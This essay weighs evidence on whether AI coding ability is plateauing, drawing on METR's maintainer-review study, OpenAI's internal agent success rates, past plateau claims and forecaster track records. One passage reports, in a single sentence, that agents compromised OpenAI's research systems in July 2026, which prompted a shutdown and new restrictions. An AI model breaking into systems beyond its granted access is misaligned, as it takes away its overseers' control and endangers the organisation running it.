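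Maintainers don't always agree about what counts as good code. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

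The tests were rarely too strict in this sample. The maintainers also reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid code. OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests, but it focused on the tasks that were hardest for models.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. But METR made the comparison easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though real projects often require tests. The tasks were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

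### Whether merge rates stopped rising

In March 2026 Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argued that METR's merge rates show no improvement over about a year. METR had drawn a gently rising line through the same data. The disagreement is easiest to see in the time horizons that METR calculated from both kinds of verdict:

| Model | Released | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' verdicts |
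|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Each model did better than the one before on the tests, but the maintainers' verdicts show no clear trend after February 2025. These time horizons are very rough because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long each task takes a person, and METR draws no conclusion from them about the rate of improvement.

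The merge rates are also too imprecise to settle the question. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 30% of 95 tasks, the standard error is about 4.7 points, or 6.9 after METR's adjustment. Two models would have to differ by almost 20 points for the difference to be clear, or somewhat less because they attempted the same tasks. A real gain of 10 points could easily look like no gain.

METR estimated that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error grew to 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. These results are weak evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, and even weaker evidence that merge rates didn't rise at all.

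Merge rates can also hide progress, because a patch with one stylistic fault counts the same as a patch that does nothing. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its code often passed tests that the older model's code had failed, and was rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

The argument's most serious weakness is that the study includes no model released after September 2025, so it can't show whether merge rates rose in 2026. FrontierCode 2.0 and Senior SWE-Bench, which also grade code quality, include newer models, and the best scores on both rose by a few points in 2026. Those gains cover short periods, but they don't suggest a standstill.

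### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also measure how agents do on the work that staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes one method, in which an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at each task and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

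In November OpenAI published new estimates that count only tasks completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

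These differences make the overall rise harder to interpret. If agents did only these two kinds of work and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of their tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in ability. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale, since OpenAI's September report shows notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. They may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would make the real gain larger than it looks.

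Higher spending could also explain part of the gain. At list prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI says such increases could have several causes, including more activity and a switch to more expensive models. If agents' spending per task also rose, some of the extra success came from the larger budget.

Other companies' figures are harder to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The figure measures how much work people delegate, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found no significant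 acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated some parts.

### How far benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks

The futurist Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading about AI ability. He claims that agents handle much shorter tasks at work than benchmarks imply, and that this gap is widening.

For the first claim, Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the estimates for each company's own models were 33 times the horizon seen inside OpenAI and 41 times that seen inside Google. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The Google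 figure draws on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The table below gives a rough check, made by fitting METR's formula to the four published OpenAI success rates above, using the geometric midpoint of each time band (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon, March 2026 | Horizon, October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

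The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his estimate of the level seems reasonable. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons at work and on benchmarks both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind. A constant gap is therefore a delay, and does not show whether progress is slowing.

One of three objections Naam records to his comparison is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. He converts ECI scores into benchmark horizons, and at recent rates an error of five points would change a horizon by a factor of about 2.3. An error of about 21 points would be needed to explain a 33-fold gap, so this objection could account for some of the gap but probably not most of it.

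Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which would make it unfair to compare the best model from any company with the work of agents at those two. This objection weakens the ratios of 133 and 177 much more than those of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for its own models.

The third objection is that some tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work, or leave out information the agent needs. This matters especially at 80% success, because no agent could reach 80% if more than a fifth of its tasks were impossible. In the rough fit, leaving out impossible tasks would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 if they were a tenth of the total, and to 44 if they were a fifth. Even the larger correction would only reduce a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

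The evidence for Naam's claim about growth is much weaker. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. The rough fit also shows slow growth from March to October, but only at 80%, where the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling about every 19 months. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months. It grew 2.6-fold over the period, compared with 3.8-fold at METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, so the gap may have widened at 50% as well, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

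The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors, because the fit extrapolates to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Success rates for shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate much more reliable.

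June to October was also an unusual period at OpenAI. On July 20 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, and it later added more restrictions. Teams had to change how they worked, and some agents may have failed at tasks because they had less access. A few months of slow growth at one company under these conditions can't show that real-world ability is levelling off.

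### Why software output is a weak test

The amount of software people produce is an imperfect measure of whether models are getting better at programming. If they are, developers who use them should finish more work, but output also depends on how many developers use AI, what their managers ask for and how quickly people can review the results.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging evidence about quality. But the doubling is weak evidence of how fast the models are improving, because the firm had set a target and developers can raise the number of pull requests by using AI more often or dividing work into smaller pieces.

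MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, describes a similar pattern at companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but he thinks it is unclear how much users have gained.

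A simple calculation shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind each release, and that everything else takes as long as before. If s is the speed-up in coding, the number of releases is multiplied by

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/s)

| Speed-up in coding | Releases compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.30 times |
| 10 times | 1.48 times |
| 100 times | 1.55 times |
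| Unlimited | 1.56 times |

The first row matches the 180% rise in activity and the 30% rise in releases, although the 36% share was chosen to produce that match. Beyond that point, even an enormous improvement in coding adds little to releases. Someone who tracked only releases would see a plateau at about 1.5 times the old level while the models kept improving. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research.

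Output can also overstate model progress. If half of all developers start using an existing model, total output may rise for years after the model has stopped improving. A capable model may also not help at all if people use it badly. METR reported in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

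Output data are still useful for judging whether AI is worth its cost and how fast it will change the software industry. To show a plateau in capability, though, they would have to come from similar tasks, users and amounts of review, with only the model changing.

### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not claiming a general plateau, but a growing gap would make a stall in open-ended work harder to detect with benchmarks.

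There is good evidence of a gap. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches for faults that tests don't measure, and Kinniment and colleagues found models much weaker on research tasks that need judgment. According to The Rundown AI's summary of OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised their agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". Narayanan says his team found limits in the creativity and judgment of AI agents doing open-ended research.

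OpenAI's success rates don't fit this distinction neatly, however. Agents did worst on code that runs finished models, even though it is fairly easy to test for speed and correct output. A task with a checkable answer can still be very hard, perhaps because it involves a large private system that the model has never seen. Some of the gap between performance on benchmarks and at work may come from this unfamiliarity rather than a lack of judgment.

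It is less clear that the gap is growing. METR's estimate that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores depends on which models and projects are included, and Naam's figures cover a few months at one company. There are also signs of progress on open-ended work, including METR's higher rating for the best model's evaluation designs. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. Narayanan thinks the limits his team found could disappear soon.

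## Past forecasts and how to weigh a new plateau claim

Four episodes between late 2024 and August 2025 led people to say AI progress was stalling. The claims were partly right about pre-training, but programming ability kept improving after each one. Most forecasters also underestimated the progress. This record is a reason to doubt the next plateau claim, though the right evidence could still make it convincing.

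### Disappointing training runs in late 2024

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less than they had hoped from expensive new models. According to the article, which NDTV republished, OpenAI had finished a first round of training for a very large model called Orion. Orion did badly on coding questions that were not in its training data, and two people familiar with the work blamed this partly on a lack of coding data. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older version, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

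This account comes about as close as any public one to the full plateau argument, which is that scarce code leads to weak pre-training, which in turn leads to weak programming. It relies on anonymous sources, though other reporters heard similar things. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes an OpenAI employee who told The Information that Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding. Platformer considered such reports accurate but easy to misread.

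Reports of a plateau in pre-training were easy to misread because developers were already trying other methods. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believed gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. They also reported that OpenAI's o1 model worked through problems in several steps before answering, and that rival companies were developing their own versions. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the Centre for Future Generations, similarly objected that pre-training is only one part of AI development.

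Programming ability rose quickly over the next six months. In Kaliaperumal's collected scores, the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.0% in October 2024 to 72.5% in May 2025. Contamination may have inflated that gain, but METR's time horizons grew too. One mathematician told Bloomberg that the recent very fast progress "just wasn't sustainable", but Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon then doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

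A shortage of code may well have held Orion back, but it did not slow overall progress in AI programming, because reinforcement learning could improve models without much new code.

### Sutskever's "peak data" talk

In December 2024 Sutskever said at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He said computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* reports that he compared data to fossil fuel.

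This was premature as a claim about supply, because the largest training sets that developers have disclosed since then are still a small part of the estimated stock of public text. It is more accurate for the best-maintained websites and for code, which are scarcer.

The talk predicted well how developers would work. Sutskever named three ways forward: agents, synthetic data and more computing at the time of use. Developers have since relied on all three. People soon used his words to support the idea that AI would stop improving, though he never said that. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025), for example, quoted the talk to explain why a new model had disappointed.

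### GPT-4.5 and the returns to pre-training

That model was Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) said that simply making pre-training bigger now faced huge costs, diminishing returns and a dwindling supply of good data. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, took the release as proof that he had been right to say pure scaling would hit a wall.

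GPT-4.5 is unusually good evidence about pre-training because it didn't reason step by step before answering. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* estimates that OpenAI may have used ten times as much computing for it as for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares both models with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
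| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the larger pre-training run multiplied the odds of solving a task by about 1.4, while the odds for o3-mini were 3.5 times those for GPT-4o. A company with a limited budget would have had good reason to invest next in reasoning.

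But GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, and on the freelance jobs it solved three times as many tasks as o3-mini. Pre-training was still improving models, though at a high price. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote on X that pre-training wasn't dead, but it wasn't the best use of computing in 2025. His judgement has held up better than Marcus's. OpenAI released o3 less than two months later, and METR measured its time horizon at about two hours, twice that of the best model in February.

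### GPT-5 and the claim that progress had stalled

The strongest plateau claims came in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) presented the model as the latest sign that progress on large language models "has stalled". The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* suggested that OpenAI might be admitting that language models could not get much better. Fortune (2025) quoted a researcher who said the capacity of a single model was "actually saturating".

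Cal Newport, who wrote the New Yorker article, laid out the reasoning on his blog in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argues that larger pre-training runs produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 but then became less effective. In his account, companies turned to post-training, which made models better at particular kinds of tasks but could not produce such leaps again.

GPT-5 was disappointing, but it was a poor test of whether bigger training runs still help, because OpenAI probably didn't try one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company was concentrating on post-training.

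Frequent releases also made GPT-5 look like a small step, because people who had used every model since GPT-4 had already seen most of the improvement. GPT-5's time horizon was less than twice that of o3, released four months earlier, but almost six doublings longer than that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

Newport was wrong that post-training could bring only small gains. The longest time horizon grew from a few hours for GPT-5 to about a work week in November 2026. He was closer to right that the gains had become more focused, since models are still much better at work that a program can check.

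Newport also quotes Marcus as saying that few companies found 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. Customers' spending suggests otherwise. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. Revenue can grow for reasons other than better models, but a nearly fivefold rise is hard to explain if the products had barely improved.

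### How the forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests readers could have corrected for this by assuming anything promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

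Two other reviews found some forecasts that overestimated progress and others that underestimated it. Epoch AI helped score a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, predicted AI progress for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, which imagined extremely fast progress. The table also includes forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and by Cotra.

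| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey median | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey median | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling time of the time horizon | 170 days | about 110 days |
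| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about a work week by November |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025 | Progress relative to their scenario | 100% | about 65%, later revised to 75% |

Greenblatt described the recent past accurately. He wrote that 2025 had brought no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. He also saw weaker returns from pre-training. Even so, he thought, correctly, that a year of progress on or above the trend made it less likely that AI was near the top of an S-curve.

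He underestimated the pace, expecting a horizon of two work weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from a one-week horizon in November 2026, models would reach two weeks by about May 2027 even at his rate of one doubling every 170 days, and by March at METR's latest rate. He had also cut his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. A reader asked whether this put too much weight on one release, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. That objection is reasonable given Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

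Cotra is a useful case because she has a good record, including third place in the survey. On January 14, 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. On March 5, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

Her second forecast may have overcorrected. If the horizon was about 40 hours in late November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December, roughly twice her first forecast and half her second. Single measurements are too imprecise to be certain that either forecast will miss, and METR has changed its tasks since she wrote.

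Todd and Cotra made a similar mistake. Each saw two possible trends, a slow one since 2019 and a faster one since 2024, and leaned partly towards the slow one. This is normally sensible because short bursts of growth often fade, but this one hadn't by late 2026.

Todd also admits he misjudged low scores. On a curve that grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost no progress in percentage points. A very hard new benchmark can therefore look stuck for a year even when models are on course to solve most of it soon.

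The survey overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and there the forecasters may have judged the models correctly but overestimated how many tasks could be solved. Their median forecast was 88%, but models could legitimately reach only about 84% if all the tasks that OpenAI later found faulty were unsolvable. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped the scores, but it assumed an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

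Forecasters who expected fast progress were not always accurate either. Progress has run at 75% of the pace in Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario, so events that the scenario fits into 12 months take 16. Still, they came closer than most people who had thought their scenario absurd.

These forecasts all cover the same two years, when progress happened to be speeding up, so their record is closer to one test than to many. Anyone who extended the recent trend did well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes this point about the best-known AI forecasters, who succeeded largely by taking steady exponential trends seriously. Forecasters who did the same in the first year of a real slowdown would make large errors.

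### Why failed claims lower the odds of a new one

One crude way to use the record is Laplace's rule of succession. If s out of n earlier claims turned out to be true, the rule estimates the chance that the next one is true as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

All four past plateau claims failed, which gives an estimated chance of 1/6, or about 17%, that a new one is right. But three of the four concerned Orion or the limits of pre-training more generally, so they arguably amount to one claim. Counting them as one leaves two independent failures and raises the estimate to 25%. Under either estimate, a new claim is unlikely but plausible before considering its evidence.

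The main evidence for both plateau claims in 2025 was a disappointing flagship model, and both times a better model from the same company or a rival followed within months. Such disappointments evidently happen quite often while progress continues, so the next one should change a forecaster's mind very little, however strongly users feel about it.

The failure of earlier plateau claims can't refute a new one, for two reasons. First, a real plateau would also come after a long run of false alarms. Second, the earlier claims failed because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over from pre-training, and nothing guarantees that another method will take over if those stop working too.

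A plateau claim deserves more weight if it gives a reason why current methods should stop working and says when. The best current example is the argument about the computing needs of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that developers said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at their current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. The longer estimate ends in early 2027. Broad measures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but a moderate slowdown would take a long time to show up in them. The argument also predicts only slower gains, which is a much weaker claim than a plateau.

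### Observations that separate the four readings

The next table lists what to expect under each interpretation of a flat line. "Public" means an outsider can usually find the information within a few months.

| Observation | Plateau | Pause | Slowdown | Saturation | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records on unsaturated tests | None from any developer | None for a while, then the old pace | Smaller or rarer | Continue at the old pace | Yes |
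| Gain per doubling of training computation | Close to zero and stays there | Close to zero until the cause passes, or normal if computing stopped growing | Lower than before, or normal if computing grows more slowly | Unchanged on harder tests | Partly, since few developers publish their computing |
| Gains in pre-trained models alone | Close to zero, with no gain from post-training to replace them | Small for a while | Possibly small | Unchanged | Mostly for open models |
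| Fields with and without automatic checks | Both stall | Both stall, then recover | Both slow, perhaps at different times | Both continue on harder tests | Yes with checks, little without |
| Cost of a fixed ability | May fall for a time, but the savings buy no new ability | Often keeps falling | Falls, perhaps more slowly | Keeps falling | Yes, through prices |
| Gap between released and internal models | Small, because internal models have stalled too | Small, or wide if companies are holding models back | Grows slowly or shrinks | No particular change | Rarely |

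New records are the most useful public evidence. They quickly distinguish saturation from the other three readings, as long as the test is sound and scores on it can still rise. A single model's failure is much weaker evidence. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating a failed experiment as new models arrive and comparing the results with those from six months or a year earlier. For a plateau claim, that means keeping a list of sound tasks that today's best models fail and running each new model on them with the same tools and spending limit.

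In 2025, gains in pre-trained models were small compared with what reasoning added, so anyone who looked only at pre-training would have wrongly expected AI coding progress to level off. Pre-training gains are most informative when considered together with post-training gains. If both stopped, the main counterexample to the plateau argument would no longer apply.

When scores stop rising, the gain from each doubling of computing helps identify the cause. If developers that double their computing still get the usual gain, the likely problem is a shortage of money, chips or electricity, and progress could resume when the supply improves. If they gain nothing, the problem lies in the methods or the data. Outsiders seldom know enough to tell which. For example, it is uncertain how much computing went into GPT-4.5.

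Progress could also plateau only on work that has no automatic checks, such as deciding what to build. New records on coding tests can't rule that out, because most coding tests with room for higher scores still rely largely on automatic grading.

Falling prices suggest that developers are still finding efficiencies. If the cost of solving a given set of tasks halves, the same budget pays for twice as many attempts or much longer ones, which often raises scores on hard problems. So if the best score stays flat while costs fall quickly, that points a little more towards a pause than a plateau. The evidence is weak, because companies can cut prices to win customers, and mature technologies often get cheaper without getting better.

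The last row can settle the question quickly, but only for people inside the companies. In August and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a major mathematical result from a model that the public could not use. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe both results and report that OpenAI's run used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours. Anyone judging by released models alone would have underestimated what AI could do that summer. A company could also keep releasing improved versions for months after its best internal model had stopped getting better.

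### A worked example of updating

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a forecaster starts with a 15% probability that a lasting slowdown has begun, counting a plateau as the extreme case. Six months then pass without a new record on the ECI. The forecaster thinks that such a gap has a probability of 0.5 under a slowdown and 0.1 otherwise. Bayes' rule gives

(0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.075 / 0.160 = 47%

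Now suppose the news is a flat score on a saturated benchmark. Such a score is likely either way, with a probability of 0.9 under a slowdown and 0.8 otherwise, so the probability of a slowdown rises only from 15% to about 17%.

| Observation over six months | Probability under a slowdown | Probability otherwise | Probability of a slowdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new ECI record | 0.5 | 0.1 | 47% |
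| At least one new ECI record | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Flat score on a saturated benchmark | 0.9 | 0.8 | 17% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 5 in the first row and about 1.1 in the last. The middle row follows from the first, because a forecaster who treats a gap as evidence of a slowdown must treat a record as evidence against one. Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest ECI record in November 2026, so the gap would reach six months in May 2027.

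The second probability, that of a six-month gap despite steady progress, deserves the most thought. It might be 0.25 if developers released few models that spring or Epoch AI was slow to add them. The result would then be 26% instead of 47%. With the original probabilities, a forecaster who started at 5% would end at 21%, and one who started at 30% would end at 68%.

"Otherwise" also includes a pause. Suppose the forecaster gives a pause 5 of the remaining 85 points and an 80% chance of causing such a gap. If the overall figure of 0.1 still holds, the forecaster gets 47% for a slowdown, 25% for a pause and 28% for steady progress with an unlucky run of releases. The gap makes a pause five times as likely as before and a slowdown about three times as likely, so it does little to show which of the two has begun. The other rows of the table of observations are more useful for that, especially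 the one on whether extra computing still brings its usual gains.

Several reports of the same event should count as one piece of evidence. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all published accounts of disappointing training runs within about a week. A forecaster who started with a 15% probability of a slowdown and doubled the odds for each account would reach 59%. But the accounts largely described the same trouble with pre-training, so the odds should be doubled only once, which gives a probability of 26%.
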